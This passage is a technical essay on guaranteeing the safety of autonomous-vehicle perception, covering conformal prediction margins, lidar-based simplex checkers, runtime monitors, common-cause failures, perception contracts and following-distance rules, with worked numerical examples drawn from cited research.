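The theorem allows for errors that may rarely occur, and the stored maximum has no stated failure rate. Conformal prediction is a statistical compromise between the two. The engineer chooses how often the margin may fail, and the method calculates the margin from labelled examples. It doesn't require a minimum IoU or errors that follow a bell curve, because it uses only the ranking of the errors by size.

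Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, use the common version, split conformal prediction. It works as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Give each example a score that measures how wrong the prediction was.
3. Choose a permitted failure rate e, sort the scores, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − e), rounded up. This score is the margin q.
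4. Add the margin q to every new prediction.

Suppose an engineer has 19 examples and accepts a failure rate of 10%. The score is the number of pixels by which the label sticks out of the predicted box on its worst side. In order, the scores are

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 31.

The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the margin is 12 pixels. If the detector reports a box that runs horizontally from pixel 100 to pixel 140, the planner receives one from 88 to 152, also extended by 12 pixels at the top and bottom.

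The guarantee comes from counting the positions that the new box's score could take when ranked with the other 19. If the new box is no different in kind from the examples, all 20 positions are equally likely. The margin fails only if the score takes one of the last two, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. Ties can only lower this probability. The outlier of 31 pixels has no effect on the margin, although it would have raised a six-sigma margin considerably.

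The same argument applies to the stored maximum. The next box's score exceeds the largest of n earlier scores with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1), as long as the network did not train on the examples. So Cheng and colleagues' rule would have a statistical guarantee if engineers measured the ratios on fresh images. The rule stores separate maxima for width and height, and either can be exceeded, so with 999 examples the failure rate for the whole box would be at most two in a thousand.

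*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), which applies the method to railway signals, gives formulas for several kinds of margin. A margin can be a number of pixels or a share of the box's width and height. For example, adding 15% of the width on each side multiplies the width by 1.3. All four edges can share one margin, as in the example above, or each can have its own. With separate margins, the failure rate for each edge must be limited to a quarter of the permitted total, so that the four together stay within it. At 2.5% per edge, at least 39 examples are needed; 19 are too few because the required position would be the 20th.

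### What the average hides

The counting argument depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally likely. This holds when they are all drawn independently from the same population, but not when the calibration examples come from summer driving and the new case comes from winter.

Even when the assumption holds, the failure rate is an average over all possible calibration sets and test images. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) stress this in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, and also that nobody can guarantee the rate for each individual image without further assumptions. If 95% of the boxes come from daylight and 5% from night, a margin that covers 92% of boxes by day and 52% by night covers 90% overall. As with missed detections, the failures may also be concentrated on a few people, and the tracker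 cannot compensate for a margin that fails for the same pedestrian in every frame.

Ries and colleagues tested the method on three driving datasets, KITTI, BDD and CODA, using EfficientDet, a detector that also estimates the uncertainty of each edge. They allowed a failure rate of 10% per edge, which guarantees that at least 60% of boxes are covered. Measured coverage was between 69% and 75%, which met the guarantee but was much lower than a planner would need. When they halved the allowed failure rate per edge on KITTI and also accounted for uncertainty about the object's class, coverage rose to 88%.

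They also compared fixed margins with margins proportional to the estimated uncertainty. If the calibrated multiplier is 2, a clearly visible car with an uncertainty of 3 pixels gets a margin of 6 pixels, and a half-hidden one with an uncertainty of 10 gets 20. At the 88% level, the average IoU between the enlarged boxes and the labels was 70% with proportional margins and 59% with fixed ones. Proportional margins thus cover less empty road for the same coverage level. This would matter in the lane example above, where a uniform factor blocked the neighbouring lane.

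Ries and colleagues trained the detector on BDD and present CODA as a case of changed conditions, in which exchangeability may fail. But they describe calculating the margins from one random part of CODA and testing them on the rest. Coverage held up because the margins came from the new conditions. This is good evidence that engineers can recalibrate an existing detector for a new place if they first collect labelled data there. It doesn't show how well margins calculated under the old conditions would work in the new ones.

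In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a rule for discarding uncertain lidar detections transfers from clear weather to rain. They chose the rule's threshold in clear weather to keep the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below 10%. In one test, this share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain.

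They also show how much data a statistical guarantee can require. Successive frames of one recording show the same objects from nearly the same position, so they are not independent examples. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes at least 299 independent recordings, even if none contains a failure. Testing the chosen threshold at the stricter confidence they use takes another 368 recordings. Their two validation sets have 150 and 45 recordings, so a dataset can be too small even with 40,000 boxes.

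### Letting missed objects count

Margins calculated from matched boxes have the same gap as the theorem, because a missed pedestrian never enters the list of scores. Andéol and colleagues try to account for misses by first calibrating the detector's confidence threshold. They use conformal risk control, which limits an average loss, such as the share of objects missed per image, instead of a simple failure rate. The engineer lowers the threshold until the average loss is within the limit, even after adding one imaginary image with the worst possible loss. For a limit of 20% and 99 images, the measured average must be at most 19.2%. The engineer then calculates margins for the boxes that pass the threshold.

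The choice of loss matters because one of the losses checks only whether the detector reports enough boxes. If an image shows three pedestrians and the detector reports three boxes around bushes, this loss is zero. The second step matches each object to the nearest box and measures the margin that box needs to cover the object. If the detector misses a pedestrian 300 pixels from the nearest box, either every box gets a 300-pixel margin or the miss counts towards the permitted failures. The tests used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, rather than driving data.

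Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, repeated part of this work and found much smaller margins. In one configuration the boxes grew by a factor of 1.24 instead of the published 4.54. They traced the difference to code that probably put boxes in the wrong place when the detector processed several images at once. Reproducing the fault on a small sample raised the factor to 4.70. The statistical guarantee still held despite the fault, since conformal prediction works for any predictor. A very large margin can therefore be a sign of a mistake, and engineers should check for one before accepting the margin.

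Taylor and colleagues then applied the threshold step to driving images, counting an object as found only if a box of the right kind overlapped it sufficiently. They allowed the detector to miss up to 20% of objects. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Calibrating separately for night brought the misses back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. However, the car has to identify the current condition to use them, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

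They also found that the detector missed 11% to 18% of objects even at the lowest threshold they used. Raising the threshold or enlarging the detected boxes by any factor cannot add those missed objects to the planner's list.

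## Adding an independent checker beside the learned detector

Enlarging boxes doesn't help with a pedestrian the network has missed, so the car needs a second way to find obstacles. One approach is to let the learned system drive and add a simpler program that can override it and apply the brakes. The simpler program only has to find things the car could hit, using an algorithm that engineers can analyse. It doesn't have to plan a route or read signs.

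Control engineers call this kind of arrangement the simplex architecture, and Rueß and Burton also describe it. Borg, Englund and colleagues recommended a similar "safety cage" around neural networks in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), after a literature review and workshops with Swedish automotive experts. The checker needs its own perception because it can't rely on the network's detections.

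### Finding obstacles by their shape

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, first work out the minimum the checker needs to know. The car avoids a collision if it stays out of every area of road that an object occupies, whatever the object is. The checker therefore needs the distance to each obstacle, with a limit on any overestimate, and a line on the road that the car can't cross without hitting the obstacle. It doesn't need to know whether an object is a person or a van, so nobody has to define a pedestrian for it.

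The checker uses Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, and each laser measures one point in each direction. The algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes hits the road, and works upwards, calculating the angle of the line between each point and the next. This angle is 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface. If the angle changes by more than a threshold, here 10°, the algorithm marks the upper point and all those above it as an obstacle.

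Suppose the lidar is 2.18 metres above the road, its beams are 0.3° apart, and one beam hits the road 20 metres ahead. The next beam hits a box 20.5 metres ahead, about 5 centimetres above the road. The line between the two points rises at 6°, which is below the threshold. The third beam hits the box at a height of 16 centimetres, directly above the second point, so the angle jumps from 6° to 90° and the algorithm detects the box.

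The proof generalises this example. If the first angle is α, the two changes are α and 90° − α. They add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold. The algorithm therefore detects any vertical obstacle that two beams hit. If only one beam hits it, detection depends on α. A box 10 centimetres high in the same place would produce only the 6° angle, and the algorithm would treat it as road.

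Bansal and colleagues extend the proof to sloping surfaces, hills, gaps under vehicles and small measurement errors. They apply the results to a roof lidar with 64 lasers and a range of 75 metres, used in a public dataset from the robotaxi operator Waymo. In the cases they plot, the minimum detectable height stays below 0.5 metres over the whole range. A standing child is tall enough to be detected throughout that range, but a person lying in the road may not be until the car is closer.

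The guarantee has several other conditions:

- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
- Every beam that hits a solid surface must return a strong enough signal. Fog, rain and smoke can prevent this, as can very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. This excludes roughly the nearest 6.7 metres, which would need other sensors.

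The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. The full algorithm then groups the points and filters out noise, and a bad filter could delete a real obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset. Of the 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the proof to apply. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected and 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and concluded that none were real misses. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into several boxes.

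They may well be right about the labels, but they inspected only the apparent failures, and label errors could also have produced apparent successes. Many of the 7,565 cases are also repeated views of the same objects. If each scene counts as one independent test, then after 16 scenes without a miss we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 17% of such scenes contain a miss.

### The override rule and the speed limit

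Bansal and colleagues' *Perception Simplex* (2022) connects this algorithm to the brakes of a simulated car that runs Apollo 5.0, an open-source driving system from Baidu. The checker applies two rules to each obstacle that the lidar algorithm finds:

1. If the learned system has also reported the obstacle, and has not put it too far away, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, calculate everywhere the obstacle could go before the car can stop. If the car's planned path enters that region, brake.

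The checker also needs a speed limit, because detecting an obstacle is no use if the car can't stop in time. If the checker detects obstacles at distance D, takes L seconds to respond and brakes at a, the earlier stopping-distance formula gives a highest safe speed of

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Bansal and colleagues take the back of a saloon car to be 0.75 metres high and calculate a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for an obstacle of that height. This limit implies that their simulated 32-laser lidar guarantees detection only up to about 21 metres, although its nominal range is 100 metres.

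The calculation assumes braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, which is too short. In the paper's timings, lidar detection takes up to 0.038 seconds and the fault check adds up to 0.010. The brakes also need time to respond. With the 6 m/s² braking and half-second delay from the earlier stopping-distance example, the limit falls to 47 km/h. Under the same assumptions, the Waymo lidar would allow about 98 km/h for obstacles at least half a metre high, if its guarantee extended to 75 metres.

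The simulation used one scenario, in which a stationary vehicle blocks the car's lane. Bansal and colleagues tried every combination of eight starting speeds and ten starting distances. They ran each combination ten times with the learned system alone, ten times with full braking from the start, and ten times with the checker active and the vehicle deleted from the learned system's output, for a total of 2,400 runs. The checker did as well as full braking below 17.71 m/s but had more collisions above that speed.

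This supports the calculation, but only 300 of the 2,400 runs tested the checker below the speed limit with a deleted vehicle. The theorem covers only obstacles that stand still or move away. The checker would also brake for a pedestrian walking into the car's path, but the theorem does not guarantee that the car would stop in time.

### Hazards without a shape

The lidar algorithm detects a traffic light's shape but not its colour. If the network reads a red light as green and the road ahead is empty, the checker does nothing. It may brake when a crossing vehicle comes close, but the theorem doesn't cover vehicles moving towards the car's path. The checker also can't read lane markings, speed limits or a police officer's hand signals, and it can't detect ice.

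The checker can't detect a pedestrian's intention. Someone waiting at the kerb can have the same shape as someone about to step off it, so the checker has to consider everywhere the person could go. A car at 50 km/h needs about 2.8 seconds to react and stop at 6 m/s², and a pedestrian can walk four metres in that time. If the checker braked for everyone who could reach the car's path in that time, it would brake constantly on a busy street.

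Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that stopping for every object a simple distance sensor detects would be too conservative. In their example, an emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. *Perception Simplex* reduces the problem by braking only for obstacles that the learned system has not reported.

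The checker stops intervening once the learned system reports an obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the checker can't determine which is safer. The checker also doesn't intervene if the learned system reports a pedestrian but wrongly predicts that they will wait, so bad predictions need a separate safeguard.

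### Monitors and what they watch

A car without lidar can still monitor its detector. Ferreira and colleagues classify external monitors by whether they examine the network's input, its internal values or its output. The table adds the lidar check and monitors that compare outputs over time.

| What the monitor watches | Example of an alarm | What engineers can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The image is darker than the permitted range | The measured value is outside the range, but not that the detector is wrong |
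| Internal activations | Neuron values differ from those seen in training | Usually nothing about the street |
| Output | One traffic light is both red and green | At least one label is wrong, if the rule is right |
| Consistency over time | A pedestrian vanishes from an open road between two frames | At least one frame is wrong, if the rule is right |
| A second sensor | Lidar finds an obstacle that the network did not report | Detection of every obstacle that meets the stated conditions |

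The lidar check is the only monitor with a proof that it will find a missed object. Engineers can only measure how often the others find one.

Many input monitors look for images unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that engineers should test whether a monitor catches wrong predictions, because some unusual images are harmless and some ordinary ones cause errors. They also recommend testing each kind of threat separately. For example, a dog is a new kind of object to a network never trained on dogs, while an overturned truck is a familiar object in an unfamiliar position. Cleaning up the image or switching to a backup sensor may help with noise but doesn't help a network recognise an overturned truck.

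*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a self-parking car that monitors conditions such as light, rain and fog. A Bayesian network, which calculates probabilities from linked causes, combines these conditions with evidence about the detector to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly. This estimate is more useful than a fixed image threshold, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector is working.

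Their method also learns the limits of safe operation from simulations. Someone should check such limits, because two of the published rules contradict each other. One puts a car outside the permitted conditions and the other puts it inside when the car travels at 60 km/h with a vehicle-lighting value of 50 lux, a visibility of 2,000 metres, a rain value of 2 and a sun angle above 0.19.

Internal activations are even harder to interpret. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes rules about neuron values as "opaque and uninformative from a system safety perspective". An engineer can specify that neuron 412 must stay below 0.7, but can't say which hazard this prevents. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) instead applies rules about behaviour over time to embeddings, the compact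 lists of numbers that a network produces from images. The logic is precise, but similar embeddings don't guarantee that two scenes are equally safe.

### False alarms and the fallback

Errors are rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector makes a dangerous error in one frame out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 90% of these errors but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other frames. In 1,000 frames, the monitor raises on average about ten false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so more than nine alarms in ten are false.

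*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* describes a way to learn readable limits for a detector and compares several monitors. In one test, two standard classifiers improved safety no more than a random monitor did. They also raised so many false alarms that driving functions could not have used the detector's output.

False alarms are a particular problem when the checker controls the brakes. At 10 frames per second, it examines 36,000 frames an hour. If one frame in 10,000 contains a false obstacle in the car's path, the car brakes unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour. Requiring three consecutive detections would remove most random errors, but it would add 0.2 seconds to the response and would not remove a false obstacle that persists, such as a cloud of exhaust.

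Unnecessary braking can cause a crash. Suppose another car follows one second behind at 50 km/h, a gap of 13.9 metres. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the car behind needs a gap of 20.8 metres to avoid a collision.

Bansal and colleagues measured the checker's effect on ordinary driving in a simulation with an obstacle in the next lane. The checker caused some extra braking but had little effect on speed. But the car started at only 1 m/s, so this is weak evidence about false alarms in normal traffic.

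Braking is also the checker's only response. It is often the best one, but a car that stops in a tunnel or on a level crossing faces a new danger. Pulling onto the hard shoulder would be safer, but the car would have to find the shoulder and check that it is clear. If it uses the learned system for this, the fallback depends on the component that may have failed. *Perception Simplex* leaves safer manoeuvres to future work.

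### When both channels miss

Two channels can be much safer than one if their errors are independent. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 encounters, both miss the same one in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. But suppose 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that makes the other channel fail too. Such a shared cause produces a common-cause failure, and these occur in 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of encounters. The remaining misses coincide by chance in about 0.0000009, so the total is about 5 in 100,000, or 50 times the independent figure.

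If p is the miss rate of each channel and β the share with a common cause, the joint rate is

βp + (1 − β)²p².

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |

In the 5% case, improving one channel may barely help. If engineers eliminated 90% of its independent misses, the joint rate would still be about 5 in 100,000, because the shared failures would remain.

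Fog can create this problem even without a direct link between the channels. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, where each channel misses 5% of obstacles, and each misses 0.05% in clear weather. Overall, each still misses about one in 1,000. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both channels miss the same obstacle about 25 times in a million, almost always in fog. If the car recognised fog reliably and refused to drive in it, both would miss only one obstacle in four million. But the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably detect fog.

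Bansal and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that haze reduces lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog reduces it to a hundredth. Dense fog would then cut the simulated sensor's range from 100 metres to 1. At that range, the beams from a sensor more than two metres up wouldn't reach the road, so the proof would not apply. The rule is probably far too pessimistic, because its own figures imply that clear air removes only about 1% of a beam's power over 100 metres, so something else must limit the range in good weather. Engineers should therefore measure the range in fog before they set a speed limit.

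Learned channels can also share training data. If neither network has seen an overturned truck, both may miss one. If annotators routinely left out people behind parked cars, both networks may learn to ignore them, and a test that uses the same labels won't reveal the misses. Running two copies of the same program doesn't help, because both contain the same mistakes. A geometric lidar algorithm avoids shared training data and labels, but it can still fail at the same time as the camera if they share a power supply or computer, or if the weather is bad.

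Testing the channels separately can't establish that they are independent. If a channel misses nothing in about 3,000 independent encounters, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. They could test both channels this way and multiply the two limits to get a joint miss rate below one in a million, but that calculation assumes independence. To show that rate directly, they would need about three million encounters without a joint miss.

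The second channel is easier to analyse when the surroundings are simple. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies a lidar check to air taxis. While the landing site is still out of lidar range, any valid return must come from an obstacle. A car never has an empty background like this because the road is always in view.

### Parallel stacks in production cars

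NVIDIA now sells driving software, used in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, that runs two systems in parallel. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end AI stack does the core driving, while a classical "safety-certified perception and planning stack" adds redundancy and safety guardrails. Both stacks belong to Halos, a wider safety programme that the company announced in March 2025.

NVIDIA's design may differ from *Perception Simplex* in an important way. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a secondary report on a demonstration drive, describes a car that picks the safer and more comfortable of the paths its two stacks propose. Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice-president cited in the report, says this is usually the AI's path. Choosing between two paths is not the same as giving the safety stack a veto, because the selection rule can pick the wrong path.

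RoboHorizon also reports that everything runs on a single Orin chip and that the car has no lidar. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, writes that the underlying platform includes diverse sensors and redundant hardware. Both accounts can be true if the redundant hardware is elsewhere in the car, but an assessor would need to know whether a chip failure can stop both stacks.

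The independent assessments that Kani lists are evidence about things other than how often both stacks miss the same pedestrian. Euro NCAP, Europe's vehicle safety assessment programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. Its tests include automatic emergency braking as well as crash protection, so the result is relevant to pedestrian safety, but it doesn't measure these shared misses. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process. Kani also states that the operating system meets the strictest level of ISO 26262, but that isn't evidence that a detector finds people. TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems, which is more relevant, but Kani gives no details of the tests.

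NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory for its partners' products. An outside body has accredited the laboratory, but NVIDIA owns it and supplies the platform those products use. According to its safety report, NVIDIA is still exploring the use of learned predictions to judge the risk of perception failures.

NVIDIA calls the CLA's system Level 2++, so the driver has to supervise it and is the final fallback. A driverless car would need stronger evidence. Kani gives no miss rate for either stack or for both together, and doesn't say whether the classical stack uses neural networks trained on the same data as the AI stack.

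## Designing the controller for bounded perception error

A detector that finds every obstacle can still place one a few metres too far away. A controller can allow for this if its designers know how large the error can be. Controllers are much easier to prove things about than detectors, because engineers have equations for how a car responds to braking and steering. They can calculate how much perception error the controller tolerates, and the detector's error then only has to stay within that limit.

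Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 mph. A driver who keeps the reading 5 mph below the limit never speeds.

### Safe states and acceptable errors

The proof starts with an invariant set R. Every state in R is safe, and from each one some command keeps the car in R. For the car that brakes for an obstacle, R can be all the states in which the obstacle is at least one braking distance away. As the car brakes, the distance to the obstacle and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so the car stays in R until it stops.

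A perception contract M gives, for each true state x, the set M(x) of outputs that perception may report. Let g be the controller, f the equations that give the car's next state, and h the perception component, whose output also depends on conditions e such as light and weather. The contract must meet two conditions:

- **Correctness:** for every x in R and every output y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is in R.
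- **Conformance:** for every x in R and all permitted conditions e, the actual output h(x, e) is in M(x).

If both conditions hold and the car starts in R, it stays there, because the controller can tolerate each output. Correctness doesn't involve the network, so engineers can prove it.

In the earlier braking example, a car at 50 km/h needed 12 metres to stop and braked when the reported distance fell to 15 metres, so it could tolerate an overestimate of 3 metres. But if the controller acts only once per camera frame, at 10 frames per second, the car travels another 1.4 metres before the next decision. The correctness condition covers the next state, so it includes this extra distance, and the tolerable overestimate falls to 1.6 metres. M(x) then contains every reported distance up to 1.6 metres above the true one, including zero, so engineers need a separate limit on underestimates to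 prevent unnecessary stops.

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "perception contract". Engineers can test whether perception conforms to the contract but can't prove it, because, as with pedestrian detection, nobody can formally describe the relevant images. The paper's safety theorem also assumes that the mathematical model of the car and its surroundings covers all their real behaviour. The 12-metre stopping distance implies braking at about 8 m/s². If ice reduces this to 2 m/s², the car needs 48 metres to stop and can hit the obstacle even if perception conforms to the contract.

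Astorga and colleagues also point out that a contract can reveal errors that did no harm during a test. A slow car on a dry road may overestimate a distance by 2 metres and still stop easily. Engineers who looked only for collisions would count this as a success, but they would find the error by checking the contract, and the same error could cause a collision at a higher speed. This check requires the true distance, so it works only on a test track or another road with equipment to measure that distance.

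### Building a contract for lane keeping

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, had already built such contracts under another name. They simulated a small electric vehicle travelling at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) in a straight lane 4 metres wide. LaneNet, a neural network that detects lane markings, provides estimates of the car's distance d from the lane centre and its heading error ψ. The controller sets the steering angle to

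ψ + arctan(Kd/v),

up to a maximum, where v is the speed and K is 0.45. If the car is parallel to the lane but 1 metre from its centre, the controller steers by about 9 degrees.

They build the contract in four steps:

1. Divide the car's possible positions and headings into between 40 and 160 cells. These cover positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15 degrees from the lane.
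2. In each cell, run LaneNet on simulated images and fit a linear formula that predicts its typical output from the true position and heading. This captures any consistent bias.
3. Use an optimisation program to find the closest output to the predicted one that would make the controller steer the car further off course.
4. Let M(x) contain every output that is closer to the predicted one than that.

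The data therefore determine the centre of the set, and the safety requirement determines its size. This makes the contract correct by construction, but some of LaneNet's outputs may fall outside the set. Drawing the set around all of LaneNet's measured outputs would make every test image conform, but the controller might not tolerate every output in the set.

Hsieh and colleagues also checked the controller's C code with CBMC, a program that looks for violations of stated properties. The code calculates the arctangent differently from the formula to avoid dividing by zero, so a proof about the formula might not hold for the code.

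Hsieh and colleagues then measured conformance on at least 300 images per cell, from three types of road in two lighting conditions. On the finest grid, more than 90% of the outputs in several cells were within the contract. They warn against reading these percentages as the probability that the car is safe, since conditions on a real road may differ from those in the sample.

Conformance was worst in the middle of the lane, where the car is safest. The original requirement was that the car's deviation from the lane centre and direction never increase. A perfectly centred car has no deviation, so if LaneNet estimates that it is 5 centimetres to one side, the controller steers by half a degree and the deviation increases. M(x) therefore contains almost nothing near the centre. Hsieh and colleagues fixed this by requiring only that the combined deviation √(d² + ψ²) stay below 1.27, with d in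 metres and ψ in radians. Conformance then improved in the middle and remained poor only where the car was near the edge and pointing outwards.

However, the relaxed requirement doesn't ensure that the car stays within the range that the cells cover. A car half a metre from the centre and pointing 60 degrees away from the lane has a combined deviation of only 1.16, but the cells stop at 15 degrees. A complete proof must also show that the car can't leave the covered range.

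Dividing the states into cells becomes impractical for more complex systems. Twenty divisions in each of six dimensions would give 64 million cells, and 300 images per cell would total about 19 billion images. In *Refining perception contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe straight lane keeping as a three-dimensional system with relatively simple dynamics, and develop the method further for aircraft landing.

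Astorga and colleagues learn the contract as a decision tree instead. A learning program builds a tree that accepts all the network's outputs on the training images. A checker then searches for an accepted output that would take the car out of R, and if it finds one, the learner uses it to revise the tree. The resulting trees can be hard to interpret. One branch requires only that θ + ψ < 0.132, where θ is the true heading in radians and ψ is the estimated one. The two apparently have opposite signs, so their sum is the heading error, and the rule limits that error to 7.6 degrees in one direction but not the other.

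Engineers can also change the controller to suit the perception component. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), a program designs a lane-keeping controller together with a simple model of perception. After each failure in simulation, the program updates the perception model and designs a new controller.

### A following distance that allows for error

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. It includes a formula for the smallest safe gap to the car ahead. The formula assumes that the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the following car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes more gently. The gap must be at least

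vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

The symbols have these meanings:

- v and u are the speeds of the following car and the lead car.
- ρ is the following car's response time.
- a is the most it can accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the most the lead car can brake.

The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the lead car's braking distance, which the following car can also use to stop.

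Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the following car accelerates by up to 2 m/s² and brakes by at least 4 m/s², and the lead car brakes by up to 8 m/s². The smallest safe gap is

15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres.

Now suppose the perception contract allows the lead car's speed to be overstated by up to 1 m/s and the distance by up to 5%. If perception reports 30 m/s, the lead car may be travelling at only 29 m/s. It would then stop in 52.6 metres instead of 56.3, so the true gap must be at least 82.8 metres. A gap of that size can appear 5% larger, so the controller must keep a measured gap of

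1.05 × 82.8 ≈ 87 metres.

The controller meets the correctness condition for any error the contract allows. The true gap is at least the measured gap divided by 1.05, and the lead car is at most 1 m/s slower than reported. The calculation assumes that the following car measures its own speed exactly.

| Assumptions | Measured gap required |
|---|---|
| Perfect perception | 79 m |
| Lead speed overstated by up to 1 m/s | 83 m |
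| Distance also overstated by up to 5% | 87 m |
| Both errors, with a response time of 0.7 s | 97 m |
| Both errors, with own braking of at least 6 m/s² | 45 m |

The response time matters more here than the measurement errors. If the 0.5-second response time doesn't include the tracker's 0.2-second delay from the earlier example, the required gap grows by 10 metres, which is more than the two errors add together. The braking assumption matters even more. Guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² would almost halve the gap, but the earlier stopping-distance example assumed 6 m/s² only on a dry road.

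At 30 m/s, a car takes 2.9 seconds to cover a gap of 87 metres, and other drivers are likely to move into it. If one pulls in 40 metres ahead at the same speed, the gap is too small and the proof doesn't apply until the car has restored the gap. Failing to detect the lead car also violates the contract.

### Correcting perception while the car drives

A car on the road doesn't know its true state x, so it can't look up M(x) to check whether the latest output conforms. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Yan Miao, Hussein Darir and Sayan Mitra therefore reverse the contract. For an output y, the inverse contract gives every true state that could have produced it:

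M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}.

In the following-distance example, a reported gap of 87 metres and lead speed of 30 m/s could come from a true gap of 83 metres and lead speed of 29 m/s. The method selects the riskiest state that is in both M⁻¹(y) and R, and the controller acts as if perception had reported that state.

The proof requires the method to rank states by risk so that any command that keeps a state in R also keeps every less risky state in R. If the contract holds, the true state is among the possible ones, so it is no riskier than the selected state. The controller's command keeps the selected state in R, so it also keeps the true state in R.

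A ranking like this works for the distance to the car ahead, because braking that is hard enough for a gap of 83 metres is also hard enough for 87. It can fail for steering. Miao, Darir and Mitra give the distance from the lane centre as an example of a risk measure. Suppose the possible states include one near the left edge of the lane and another just as near the right edge. Both have the same risk by this measure, but steering right corrects the first and takes the car out of the lane in the second. The theorem doesn't apply here, even if the inverse contract contains the true state.

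A safer approach is to look for one command that works for every possible state. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) gives a condition for choosing safe commands despite measurement errors. If the possible states are too far apart, no single command works for all of them, so the controller has to slow the car earlier or perception has to become more accurate.

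Miao, Darir and Mitra learned the inverse contract from about 5,000 examples collected in three hours of simulated driving. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose parameters vary randomly from one run to the next, so repeated runs produce a range of possible states. They then tested the method in the CARLA simulator in 54 scenarios, which combined three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers.

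With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely. With YOLOv8n detecting the car ahead and LaneNet detecting the lane, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. In all 45 scenarios with fog and rain, it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe.

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios corrected |
|---|---|
| Kinematic | 15 of 15 |
| Stanley | 12 of 15 |
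| Pure Pursuit | 6 of 15 |

Miao, Darir and Mitra attribute the 12 remaining failures to non-conformance because, in the logs, the true state was sometimes outside the inverse contract. They may be right, but this also happened in 8.8% of their separate test data, so it probably happened in some successful runs too. Comparing how often it happened in successful and failed runs would be better evidence. The large differences between steering controllers suggest that the controller also matters, although each controller takes the car through different states.

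In the 33 corrected scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. This suggests that the correction slowed the car only slightly, but completion time is a crude measure of unnecessary intervention. On one road layout with the kinematic controller, the increase was 2.6% in all six kinds of weather, including clear skies, so any extra caution in fog had no visible effect on completion time.

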